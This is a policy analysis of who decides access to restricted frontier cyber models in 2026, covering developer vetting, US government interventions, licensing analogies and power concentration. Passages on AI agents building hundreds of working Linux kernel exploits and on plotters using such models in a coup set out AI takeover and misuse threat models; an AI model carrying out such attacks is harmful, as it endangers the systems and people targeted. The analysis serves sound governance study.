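OpenAI decides who joins Daybreak, who loses access and what happens to complaints. A government or an independent licensing body could make these decisions instead. The United States government began to take part in 2026, although Congress had passed no law on how it should decide.

### The developer as gatekeeper

A developer knows its own model better than anyone else and has tested it without safeguards. The developer can also compare what an approved user promised to do with what the user later asks for, unless the customer has zero data retention. It can change its rules within weeks, as Anthropic did with its review times.

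An AI company has limited information about applicants. It can check a passport and a business register, but it can't see intelligence reports about front companies. It may not know that a competitor refused the same applicant last week.

A developer's commercial interests also affect its decisions. It earns money from each customer it admits, and loses money and reputation if one of them causes a disaster. These pressures may roughly balance for a large customer but not for a freelancer, because refusing a freelancer costs the company one subscription, while the public loses whatever that person would have protected. The company therefore has little reason to examine a small applicant carefully when it has doubts.

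A developer answers mainly to its owners and customers, so a refused applicant can do little except reapply, if the rules allow it, or try another developer. Trying another developer helps only while several companies offer similar models.

OpenAI holds that companies should not decide alone. According to EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

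### The June interventions

Until June 2026, the US government mainly tested models, while the companies still chose their own users. By May, all five major American developers had agreed to give a Commerce Department testing centre early access to their models, and the centre had completed more than 40 assessments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

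President Trump's executive order of 2 June, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the government a part in that choice. It set up the following process:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), a spy agency, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer that takes part gives the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to anyone else.
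3. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who get the model early.

Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* reports that an earlier draft had allowed the government 90 days, and that the order gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The order does direct agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access where appropriate. A company might overlook these defenders because they bring in little revenue.

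Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use the selection against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict, since the Defense Department had labelled it a supply-chain risk and the company had sued.

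On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the directive covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. It did not order a general shutdown, according to CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*. But Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, arguing that it had no other way to comply.

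A company that sells to the public doesn't normally know its customers' citizenship. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig told developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed controls for this.

The government did not publish the directive. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that outsiders knew the directive's legal basis only from Anthropic's description of an "export controls directive" that cited national security.

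Mythos 5 returned on 26 June, but only for a small approved group. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT‑5.6 Sol to roughly 20 customers instead of launching it openly as planned. OpenAI wrote that it had shared these partners' participation with the government, which could mean that it only sent a list. In *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, published in the Los Angeles Times, the Associated Press went further and said the administration had approved the partners.

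Both restrictions were short. Fable 5 was unavailable for about two and a half weeks, and Sol was limited for 12 days. The government had lifted the export controls by the end of June. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT‑5.6 for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

### The unpublished framework

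In mid-July, CNBC cited anonymous sources in reporting that the White House had begun to dictate who could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). One source said that Gold Eagle, a new government clearinghouse for software flaws, would put the White House in charge of approving recipients. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and said that decisions on their timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

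The denial is consistent with the order, which makes participation voluntary. But OpenAI had just given up an open launch at the government's request, and by October the government and Anthropic were jointly vetting applicants for the company's highest tier. The government clearly influenced who got access, but the public evidence doesn't show that it made the final decision every time.

The order set a deadline of 1 August for a framework to govern all this. A few days before, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed the questions still open, including how the review would work and whether it was truly voluntary. The administration finished on time, but the official who confirmed this to CBS News gave no details (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*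 (Tucker, 2026) reported that lawmakers were meanwhile attacking what they called an "ad-hoc" strategy.

The framework reportedly covers only closed models, which would leave out the open-weight models that determine how long a restriction lasts. However, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed the framework's coverage as unknown in mid-October. In late August, the NSA's deputy director declined to say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

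In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the AI review framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the group. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration had previewed the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition argued that this strengthens the biggest developers, because they can prepare for rules that their competitors have to guess.

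The government has a good reason to keep the framework's test classified: if the test were public, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. But the government could still publish who may become a trusted partner, how long a review takes and how to challenge the result.

Applicants needed to know the conditions for access so they could show that they met them. Trusted-partner status had become one of the "hottest tickets in corporate America", according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*, but there was widespread confusion in September about who had it.

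A company refused access also has little legal recourse. The order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. The company might sue under another law, but it would probably first have to prove that the government made the decision. The White House could say the developer decided, and the developer could say it was following a government request.

By December, the administration had turned to the companies' own controls. In late September, six companies had signed an accord with the White House that relies on internal controls and independent audits. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes this as continued self-regulation. On 1 October, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross warned against overregulating AI and asked for closer cooperation with industry, according to *National cyber director* (Starks,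 2026). About a week later, however, the president's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

The task force met the companies on 3 December and set dates for them to hire external auditors, by the end of the year, and for a committee of each company's board to aim to review compliance, by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The announced steps include no public criteria for choosing trusted partners and no way for those turned down to appeal.

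### The arguments over government vetting

Officials wanted to secure American systems before a powerful hacking tool spread. David Sacks, who co-leads the president's council of science and technology advisers, recalled that Anthropic's chief executive had come to Washington in April and described Mythos as a cyber weapon. Sacks thought the description had alarmed people too much but had "some truth" in it. A period of government testing gives defenders a head start, as Glasswing did.

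Critics disputed the factual basis for the Fable directive more than the principle of vetting. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford University, said that almost nobody in his field saw any factual basis for it. He had reviewed Amazon's analysis of research on Fable and found no risks beyond those posed by other public models, including Chinese ones. At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics raised concerns in a letter to Cairncross and the commerce secretary, according to Combs (2026), in *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*.

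On the public record, the critics have the better case. Stamos asked how much Fable added to what attackers could already get, which is the right question. His evidence has limits, since Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud provider and has an interest in the model's return. The government may also have had classified evidence that he did not see. But it never published a reason and lifted the ban within weeks. Anthropic said the department had cited only a vague risk that the models could be compromised.

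OpenAI accepted the limited release of Sol because it considered this the fastest way to a broad release, but it wrote that a government approval process should not become "the long-term default". It also said that Sol did not cross its own risk threshold. If so, the government restricted a model that OpenAI would have released to everyone.

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argued in August that the result was in effect a licensing system. The Commerce Department had forced one company's models offline, so the next company had good reason to agree to a "voluntary" request. The think tank accepted that the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It objected that one president could do this in secret, without clear authority from Congress.

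The companies' compliance supports that argument but doesn't prove it. OpenAI may have wanted good relations with the government anyway, and it got its broad launch in less than two weeks. A clearer test would be for a developer to refuse such a request and release its model, but there is no public example of that.

Sacks worried about the consequences of delay. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, he wrote that "this is how you lose the AI race" and that other countries would not follow American rules.

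Another objection is that the government may lack the staff to judge models well. It has intelligence about attackers and has tested models from several companies, which no single developer can do. But its civilian testing centre has a budget of only $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. By November, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared political influence on its findings, while others hoped the connection would bring it money and attention.

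### Access across borders

The June directive used nationality as a credential. Nationality is easy to check with a passport but is weak evidence of intent. The rule excluded the foreign engineers who had helped build Fable 5, and would have let an American criminal keep using it.

It also excluded allies. An analyst at ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, could not have used either model. At NATO, an American officer could have used one, but a Canadian colleague could not. When asked whether this contradicted American efforts to build an alliance on AI, the State Department replied that protecting critical technologies is compatible with American dominance in technology.

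A government that never uses the model for defence can still merit access, because it may find faults the developer missed. AISI, the British government's testing institute, had routinely tested major models before release. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until the United States had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays a Politico report. A senior official said the US government first wanted to make sure American systems were secure.

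AISI, the better-funded of the two national testers, did not get access to Claude Mythos 5.1, one of the strongest models. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations. AISI did test GPT‑6 Astra before release, and its director told Parliament that it still had early access to some of the world's most capable models.

The administration reversed the request in October, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The account comes from one newspaper, and neither the White House nor the companies had confirmed it when Reuters reported it. If it is right, British access changed twice in about a month without any published rule. A foreign institute that plans months of testing can't rely on such an arrangement.

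Public laboratories offer foreign researchers another route to restricted models, and the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab is intended to provide one. Such a laboratory could vet its researchers once and supervise their work on its own premises. If it accepts outsiders, it could also help the biologist who has no employer and whom OpenAI's rules exclude. It would still need American companies to supply the models and the American government to permit it.

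### An independent licensing body

No independent body yet licenses the users of dangerous AI capabilities. The auditors under the September accord monitor the safety of models and do not judge applicants. The companies also hire these auditors, so an auditor has a reason to avoid findings that might lose it the contract.

Most proposals concern the government's power to restrict a model, but their safeguards would also suit decisions about which users get access. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure of any restriction, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. Legal scholars add that a licensing agency would need clear standards and quick decisions, and that the government should have to justify each refusal. In the United States, Congress would probably have to give an agency licensing authority first.

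The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission is an example of such a body in another hazardous field. It decides who may hold radioactive material, which hospitals use to treat cancer and companies use to check pipes for cracks. The president appoints its five commissioners with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. A refused applicant can ask for a hearing and then go to a federal court. Neither Anthropic's programme nor the June order offers anything comparable.

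In 2007, investigators working for Congress invented a company, obtained a genuine licence from the commission within weeks, and altered it so that it seemed to allow larger purchases. The commission tightened its checks, but in a later test one of three invented companies still got a licence. An independent gatekeeper can therefore be as easy to deceive as a company. The digital certificates that SecureDNA uses would expose an altered licence, but not a fake company.

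Fixed terms and limits on how many members can come from one party protect a licensing body's independence only as long as the president respects them or the courts enforce them. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Hanson said there was no cause.

An AI licensing body would also face two difficulties that the nuclear commission does not. First, AI models change every few months, whereas radioactive material stays the same for years. By the time a six-month appeal ended, open models could have caught up with closed ones in cybersecurity. Second, the body would depend on developers to learn what each new model can do, unless the law gave it access to versions without safeguards.

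### Dividing the decision

The table compares the gatekeepers as they operated in 2026, with the nuclear commission as the example of an independent body.

| Gatekeeper | Knowledge | Interests | Accountability | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own model and how customers use it | Revenue, and avoiding a disaster | Owners, customers, contract law | Anthropic: reapply after seven days. OpenAI in August: no retry or appeal after failed verification |
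| US government | Intelligence about attackers; tests of several companies' models | National security, but also political conflicts with companies | Congress, courts and voters, who cannot see the framework | No enforceable right under the June order |
| Independent body | Inspections of applicants; would need developers' help with models | Its legal task, and avoiding blame for an accident | Published law, Congress and courts | A hearing, then a federal court |

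Because no gatekeeper is best in every column, a scheme could require approval from more than one, but this can exclude many honest applicants. In the earlier example of 100,000 applicants, the original check admitted five attackers and refused about 5,000 honest applicants. If a developer and a government each ran such a check independently and both had to agree, they would admit about one attacker in every two rounds of applications and refuse about 9,750 honest applicants in each round. That is more than 1,000 additional refusals for each additional attacker stopped.

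A second gatekeeper would add less if both looked at the same documents, because a good forgery would deceive both. A second check is most useful when it draws on information the first gatekeeper lacks. For example, a government could check applicants against its intelligence on front companies and report only the matches, without reviewing everyone's professional record again.

A better division would let each gatekeeper do what it does well. The developer would make the first decision, because it can act within days. The government would warn the developer about particular applicants and publish minimum conditions for admission. An independent panel would hear appeals and could review confidential evidence that an applicant can't show to a company.

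Such a panel could start small. In the example, the developer refuses about 5,000 people. If all of them appealed and each case took two hours, the panel would need about six full-time reviewers for a year. It could hear urgent cases first, such as an appeal from a hospital under attack, and grant temporary access while it examined the rest.

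## Whether restricted access concentrates power

Restricted access gives some organisations a capability that others can't have. *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), a commentary from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, argues that this leaves control over AI with a few companies and US agencies. Users lose influence over tools they depend on, and competition weakens. Foreign governments that see the US cut off access may turn to Chinese models.

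The think tank also believes that restriction distracts from repair. It points out that the Trump administration proposed cutting the 2027 budget of CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, by $700 million. But the administration could have proposed that cut even if no AI model had been restricted, so the proposal is weak evidence that restriction caused it.

"Power" can mean four things here:

- Power over markets is the ability to win customers or raise prices because competitors lack the model.
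- Power over security is the ability to get one's own systems repaired before other people's.
- Political power is influence over governments and, at the extreme, control over the use of force.
- The gatekeeper's own power is its ability to admit applicants, refuse them and remove them later.

A scheme can spread the power to use a capability while concentrating control over who has access to it. If Anthropic admitted every hospital in the world, the protection would reach patients everywhere, but Anthropic could still cut off any hospital.

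For any of the four, the charge depends on these premises:

1. The capability gives its holders a real advantage.
2. The scheme gives it to fewer actors, or to stronger ones, than the alternative would.
3. The advantage lasts long enough to become durable.
4. Nothing else checks the holders.

If one of them is false, the scheme may still treat excluded practitioners unfairly, but it is much less likely to give anyone lasting power over them.

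### How large the advantage is

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) provides the best evidence. It counts the software flaws that firms published in the six months before and after Glasswing's launch, comparing 13 Glasswing members with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from all its models. Relative to the Chinese firms, the members' disclosures rose by about 120%, or about 36 extra flaws per firm each month, on top of an earlier average of 29. Disclosures of serious flaws rose even faster, and the members took no longer than before to fix flaws that outsiders reported.

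Chinese firms are an imperfect comparison because they are smaller and publish flaws under stricter state rules. Mosk therefore also compared the members with 26 large firms outside China. The increase was then only about 40%, and the statistical evidence for it was weaker. This comparison had to end in May because some of the 26 might have joined after that. It may also understate the advantage, because Anthropic had given the model to more than 40 organisations it did not name, which could include some of the 26.

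It is fairly well established that members have an advantage in finding and fixing flaws, but not that they are safer as a result. Both before and after the launch, the members together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. Mosk's data rule out a doubling of this number but not a moderate rise or fall. A benefit could still appear later, because attackers had probably prepared many of their 2026 attacks before the launch.

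### Who got in

Glasswing grew in stages, and the names of most participants are still secret.

| Date in 2026 | Who got access | What is public about them |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 11 launch partners besides Anthropic | Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks, all based in the United States |
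| 7 April | More than 40 other organisations | They build or maintain critical software |
| 19 May | IBM | It announced its own membership |
| 2 June | About 150 organisations | They are based in more than 15 countries; new sectors include power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware |

The launch partners include some of the richest companies in the world. Anthropic had a reason to choose such organisations, as it estimated that for most of the partners it added in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing partners by how many people an attack could affect will nearly always select large organisations, even if the gatekeeper has no wish to favour them.

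The benefits are also less concentrated than the list of members makes them look, because repairs to widely used software protect everyone who runs it. But software that a local contractor wrote for a village clinic gets no such protection, because nobody with access has a reason to search its code for flaws.

Access depended on location as well as size. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got access in June. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026), a paper on the consequences for Africa, found no African organisation in the scheme. It attributes this to a choice made by a private American company under American strategic conditions, which no African government could change. Since Anthropic did not name the organisations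 it added in June, outsiders can't check whether any of them are African.

OpenAI's programme began with organisations similar to Glasswing's. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists 17 participants, eight of them banks or investment firms. Five of the 17 (Cisco, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks) were also Glasswing launch partners. Both companies may simply have wanted users with strong security, but the overlap shows that a second gatekeeper doesn't necessarily admit different organisations.

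### What access cost

Anthropic offered Glasswing participants up to $100 million in credits for using Claude Mythos Preview during an initial period. Split equally among the roughly 50 initial participants, that would have been up to about $2 million each. After that period, Anthropic planned to charge participants $25 per million tokens of input and $125 per million tokens of output. A token is a piece of text, usually shorter than a word.

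Prices have since fallen. Anthropic charges approved users of Claude Mythos 5.2 $8 per million tokens the model reads and $40 per million it writes. Suppose one scan of a company's code requires the model to read 100 million tokens and write 10 million. The scan would have cost $3,750 at the earlier prices and costs $1,200 now. Daily scans for a year would have cost about $1.4 million and would now cost $438,000. A large bank can easily afford either amount, but a small water utility probably can't afford even the lower one.

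The credits therefore went to a group that included many companies with little need for them. Anthropic also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, and OpenAI committed $10 million in credits to widen access. The first recipients of OpenAI's credits, however, were four specialist security firms rather than organisations like the water utility.

### The alternatives to a restricted scheme

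If a developer withheld the model completely, even fewer people could use it. Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, expects developers to use their best systems internally for long periods before release, and possibly never to release some of them. Its 2025 paper *AI Behind Closed Doors* describes two advantages this gives a developer. The developer's staff can use a version with fewer safeguards than customers get, and they can apply it to valuable work such as automating AI research.

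METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that employees could misuse a model that has not been publicly deployed, for ideological or practical reasons. METR, which tests AI models independently, also thinks society probably does not want a few individuals to decide in secret how to use very powerful systems. Sharing Mythos with 200 organisations spreads power more widely than leaving such decisions to a few individuals.

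The developer can still use its own model under an access scheme. Amos Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, raises a similar concern about government review. It cites reports that a successor to Mythos finished training in late June and fell outside the export controls then in force. If those reports are right, the developer had a stronger model than any approved user, and adding more users to Glasswing would not have changed that.

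Open release would remove the gatekeeper's power to choose users, but it would help attackers sooner than defenders. An attacker can use a new model the day it is released and needs only one unrepaired flaw. A hospital has to find its flaws, test the repairs and choose a time when it can safely restart its machines. The paper on Africa criticises Glasswing for excluding Africans, but also predicts that attackers will benefit before under-resourced defenders once the capability spreads. For small defenders, open release would probably shift power from large technology companies to criminals.

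Glasswing looks worse when compared with a wider scheme. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) contrasts a small closed circle with OpenAI's programme, which the company said was growing to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. In June, Anthropic itself wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. By then it had admitted about 200 organisations, at most one for every 1,000 organisations and people it thought would need access.

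The comparison is somewhat too favorable to OpenAI, because its model was weaker and a developer can share a weaker model widely at less risk. Mosk reports that Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on ExploitBench and GPT‑5.5 scored 40.7. But Anthropic opened a tier to individuals six months after the launch, so wider access was possible by then, if not earlier.

### When a short lead becomes a lasting one

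The Stimson Center cites an estimate that open models trail closed ones by six to nine months, and argues from it that restrictions can't protect anyone for long. The same estimate is a problem for its main charge, because a lead that disappears within a year seems unlikely to consolidate anyone's power.

However, a developer can renew the lead. Suppose it gives approved users a better model every four months, and outsiders need six months to match each one. Outsiders match the April model in October, but approved users have had its successor since August. Approved users therefore stay ahead, even though the advantage from each model lasts no more than six months.

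Anthropic's releases fit this pattern. Mythos Preview came out in April and Mythos 5 in June, and approved users had Mythos 5.2 by early December. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, which tests whole cyber operations, up from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1. The group with access had grown by then, so the lead was moving from 200 organisations to anyone who could pass the checks.

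A permanent lead matters less for finding flaws than for winning clients. If an outsider finds a flaw six months late but before any attacker does, the delay does no harm. But a firm that wins a client during those six months may keep the client for years. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products as well as protect their own systems, so early access could have helped them compete. Mosk's data cover flaws but not sales, so they can't show whether this happened.

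### What research on occupational licensing suggests

Economists have studied a similar question for decades, namely what happens when people need a licence to do a job. Kleiner and Krueger (2013), in *Analyzing the Extent and Influence of Occupational Licensing on the Labor Market*, surveyed American workers and found that 29% had a government licence for their work. Licensing was associated with about 18% higher pay. The difference was much smaller for certification, which gives a worker an official title but lets others do the same job without it. Some of the 18% may reflect differences in ability that the survey didn't measure.

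Licences also keep people out of occupations. Blair and Chung (2019), in *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?*, compared places on either side of state borders where only one state required a licence, and estimated that licensing reduced the number of workers in an occupation by 17% to 27%.

The effect of licensing on quality varies. In *Consumer Protection in an Online World* (2020), Farronato and colleagues studied a website where people hire workers for home repairs. Stricter licensing rules were associated with less competition and higher prices, but not with more satisfied customers. In *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (2020), Anderson and colleagues found that American midwife licensing laws of the early twentieth century reduced deaths among mothers by roughly 7%. A mother could not easily judge a midwife's training beforehand, and a mistake could kill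 her, so licensing midwives had much more to add than licensing house painters does.

Access tiers resemble the rules that limit what nurse practitioners (nurses with advanced training) may do without a doctor, which are stricter in some American states than in others. Kleiner and colleagues (2016), in *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, found that stricter rules raised the price of a child's check-up by 3% to 16%, but found no evidence that they affected infant deaths. An access scheme could likewise raise costs without making anyone safer if it kept routine work in a tier that few people can enter.

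These percentages do not apply directly to AI schemes. A security tester without Mythos can still work legally, so approval is more like a certificate than a licence, and certificates had a much smaller effect on pay. Approval could become more like a licence if clients began to hire only testers with access. The gatekeepers' interests also differ, because members of a profession gain when a licensing board keeps competitors out, while an AI company earns money from each additional user.

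The aims also differ, because a plumber's licence protects the customer, while a cyber scheme mainly protects people an attacker might target. The scheme could therefore prevent serious harm without making approved users' clients any happier.

Mosk has more direct findings on bug bounty hunters and other outside researchers, who had no access to Mythos and suddenly had to compete with companies that did. Researchers who had previously worked only on members' software reported 57% fewer flaws in that software than the statistical model would predict without that exposure. They reported about two and a half times as many in the software of other firms outside China, and were no more likely to stop reporting altogether.

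Outside reports to the member firms roughly tripled, mostly because of newcomers with no credited finds in 2024. This is the opposite of what Blair and Chung found for licences. But Mosk counted reports, not income, and companies appear to have lowered their rewards, so the researchers may be doing more work for less money.

### Who can check the holders

In the spring, almost nobody could overrule Anthropic. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* pointed out that no regulator could have made the company hold Mythos back, and no government could have stopped a wide release. Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the public was relying on the discretion of a few executives.

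In June, the government forced two Anthropic models offline. This weakens the claim that nothing checks the developer, but the power to do this was itself concentrated. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the administration's unpublished review framework a "de facto licensing regime", according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. Hatheway had warned in May that a review run by intelligence officials and influenced by large technology companies would be no better than leaving decisions to the executives.

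Outside experts could be another check, but few have the means to test the models. Hatheway writes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go into the private sector. A court or parliament that wanted to question a company's decision might struggle to find someone who could test the model and did not depend on the industry.

Choosing who gets access can also force a company to take sides in politics. Suppose a government facing mass protests asks for access to secure its election computers, and the opposition says the government will use the model to spy on them. Granting access would help the government, but refusing may leave the election open to attack. The company would face similar choices about an ally that is becoming a dictatorship, or a powerful autocracy that demands the access a smaller democracy already has.

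A simple rule, such as admitting only credible defenders, does not settle these cases. An American company may think first of the cloud providers its customers use, while a citizen of another country may consider the national cybersecurity agency the most important defender. Under the United Nations' principles on business and human rights, companies should avoid contributing to abuses, which gives a developer grounds to refuse some governments. But the principles don't establish which side of a disputed election is legitimate.

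### The risk of a coup

A coup would be the most serious form of concentrated power. People who seize a government usually need many others to cooperate or stand aside, and soldiers, officials and engineers can refuse. A model that carries out cyberattacks could do some of the work that plotters would otherwise need these people to do. During a constitutional crisis, a small group might use it to cut off its opponents' communications or disable automated weapons. A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to keep secret.

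Glasswing could make such a plot harder, because its members can repair telephone networks and power grids before an attacker has a similar model. But it also creates new targets. SiliconANGLE quotes Justin Beals, who runs the security company Strike Graph, as warning that organisations with access become more valuable to attackers. Plotters could infiltrate one of them or put pressure on the developer, or they might already work there.

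The published tests show a much more limited ability. According to Mosk, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network in three of ten attempts, and the network had no active defenders. Later models are stronger, but taking over a network is only one part of taking over a country, because a group would still need people to obey it afterwards.

Open release would let many more groups attempt this kind of sabotage, although their opponents would have the same model. In a struggle for control of the state, a capability is more dangerous when only one side has it. The risk therefore depends less on the number of approved users than on whether they are independent of one another, because even a thousand users provide little protection against a president they all answer to.

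### When gatekeepers share a list

A refused applicant can try another developer, which limits each developer's power. This protection works only if the developers decide separately.

Suppose two developers offer similar models, and each wrongly refuses 20% of legitimate applicants. If 10,000 legitimate applicants try both, the number shut out depends on how closely the decisions are related. With p as the share each developer refuses and r as the correlation between their decisions:

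share refused by both = p² + r × p(1 − p)

| How the developers decide | Correlation (r) | Share refused by both | Applicants shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0 | 4% | 400 |
| With partly shared information | 0.5 | 12% | 1,200 |
| From one common list | 1 | 20% | 2,000 |

The common list shuts out five times as many legitimate applicants as independent decisions do, although neither developer has become stricter. Adding a third developer would reduce the number shut out from 400 to 80 if all three decided independently, but the number would stay at 2,000 if all three used the common list.

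Sharing a list does stop more attackers. Suppose 50 attackers also apply, and each developer rejects 90% of them. An attacker who tries two independent developers has a 19% chance of getting into at least one (1 − 0.9²), compared with 10% under a common list. The list would stop four or five more attackers and shut out 1,600 more legitimate applicants, or about 360 for each attacker. As with stricter entry checks, that trade-off makes sense only for the most dangerous tools.

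Even without a formal list, developers who ask for the same certificates and business records will probably refuse many of the same people. A government that vets applicants for several companies could also pass the same mistake on to all of them.

### When the charge holds

Restricted access concentrates market power if approved firms use their early access to win customers or contracts that they keep after others catch up. The evidence so far doesn't show this. Outside researchers kept working and newcomers arrived, though possibly for lower rewards. The concern would be stronger if clients or insurers began to require access to a restricted model.

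In security, the charge that restricted access concentrates power holds if the gatekeeper could safely admit more defenders but doesn't, and if those left out can't get similar protection from fixes made by others. Glasswing came close to meeting both conditions in its first months, at least for organisations that write their own software. The wider tiers have since weakened the charge for defenders in countries where Anthropic offers its services, but they don't help Chinese or Russian firms, which Anthropic deliberately bars.

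Restricted access concentrates political power if one company or government has a capability that could decide a conflict and the institutions that might resist that company or government lack it. No public test shows that any model has such a capability. Mistakes would be hardest to reverse in this case, so a gatekeeper has reason to check who controls its approved users before the capability exists.

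The conditions for the gatekeeper itself to gain power are easier to meet. It has power over a practitioner who needs the model, has no equivalent elsewhere and has no independent body to appeal to. Many users of the strongest cyber models were in roughly this position in late 2026. Admitting more people doesn't solve the problem, because the gatekeeper can still remove any of them.

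## How exclusion can cost practitioners their knowledge

Excluded practitioners may lose knowledge as well as tools. Some of that knowledge becomes hidden expertise, which only approved users have or which exists only inside a model, so others can't see, check or learn it.

OpenAI's security team produced an example in October 2026. Its AI agents attacked the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and used ten techniques that the team had never seen. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026), OpenAI showed the techniques to outside kernel experts, who didn't know them either. OpenAI then left the details out of its published account for safety reasons, so other kernel specialists know that the techniques exist but not how they work.

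### Three kinds of loss

Suppose a freelance researcher looks for flaws in the Linux kernel and can't get into Daybreak Red. She could lose knowledge in three senses:

- Her skill decays if clients move to approved competitors and she stops practising.
- Her skill falls behind if she can still do everything she could do last year, but approved users can now do much more.
- Approved users conceal knowledge from her if they discover something and don't publish it.

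Whether exclusion is to blame depends on what her situation is compared with.

| Loss | If everyone had the model instead | If nobody had the model |
|---|---|---|
| Decay | She might lose more skill, because she would do less by hand | She would keep the clients, and the practice, that exclusion costs her |
| Falling behind | She would have learned to use the model | She would know no more than she does now, but neither would her competitors |
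| Concealment | More people would find things, and some would publish them | Discoveries that need the model would not exist |

Without the model, probably nobody would know the ten techniques yet, so the freelancer lost nothing by being excluded. She is worse off only compared with open release, which would also have given the techniques to criminals.

### Findings that stay confidential

OpenAI's agents built working attacks on 948 kernel flaws, each of which gives an ordinary user complete control of the machine. When the ten-day analysis ended, the kernel's maintainers had patched 61 and had patches waiting for another 43, and 299 were under public discussion. IBTimes Australia reports that 588 of the flaws were previously unknown, which equals 948 minus the 61 patched and the 299 under discussion. If OpenAI counted this way, other people had already found more than a third of the flaws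 independently.

Johnson reported that the owners had patched everything, but OpenAI was still sending reports to the Linux maintainers at the time. Most of the 948 flaws were therefore still known only to OpenAI and whoever it had told.

Security researchers have long kept unpatched flaws secret, but the secrecy usually ends when the patch is released, because anyone can study the patch to work out what was wrong. A technique can work against many flaws, including undiscovered ones, so OpenAI has a reason to keep it secret long after the patches are out. The freelancer probably loses more from secrecy about techniques than from secrecy about flaws, because she can reuse a technique on her next job but has little use for a flaw that has already been fixed.

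### Skill that comes from practice

People who use a powerful model also gain tacit knowledge, skill that nobody can fully write down. OpenAI's Linux project gives some idea of what they learn.

The agents first narrowed the search to about 7% of the kernel's code, the parts that matter for security and that an ordinary user can reach. They reported 2,308 possible flaws within 12 hours and reproduced 1,724 of them in another 30 hours. OpenAI found that the hard part had shifted from discovering flaws to deciding which findings were real, how serious they were and which ones the maintainers should see first.

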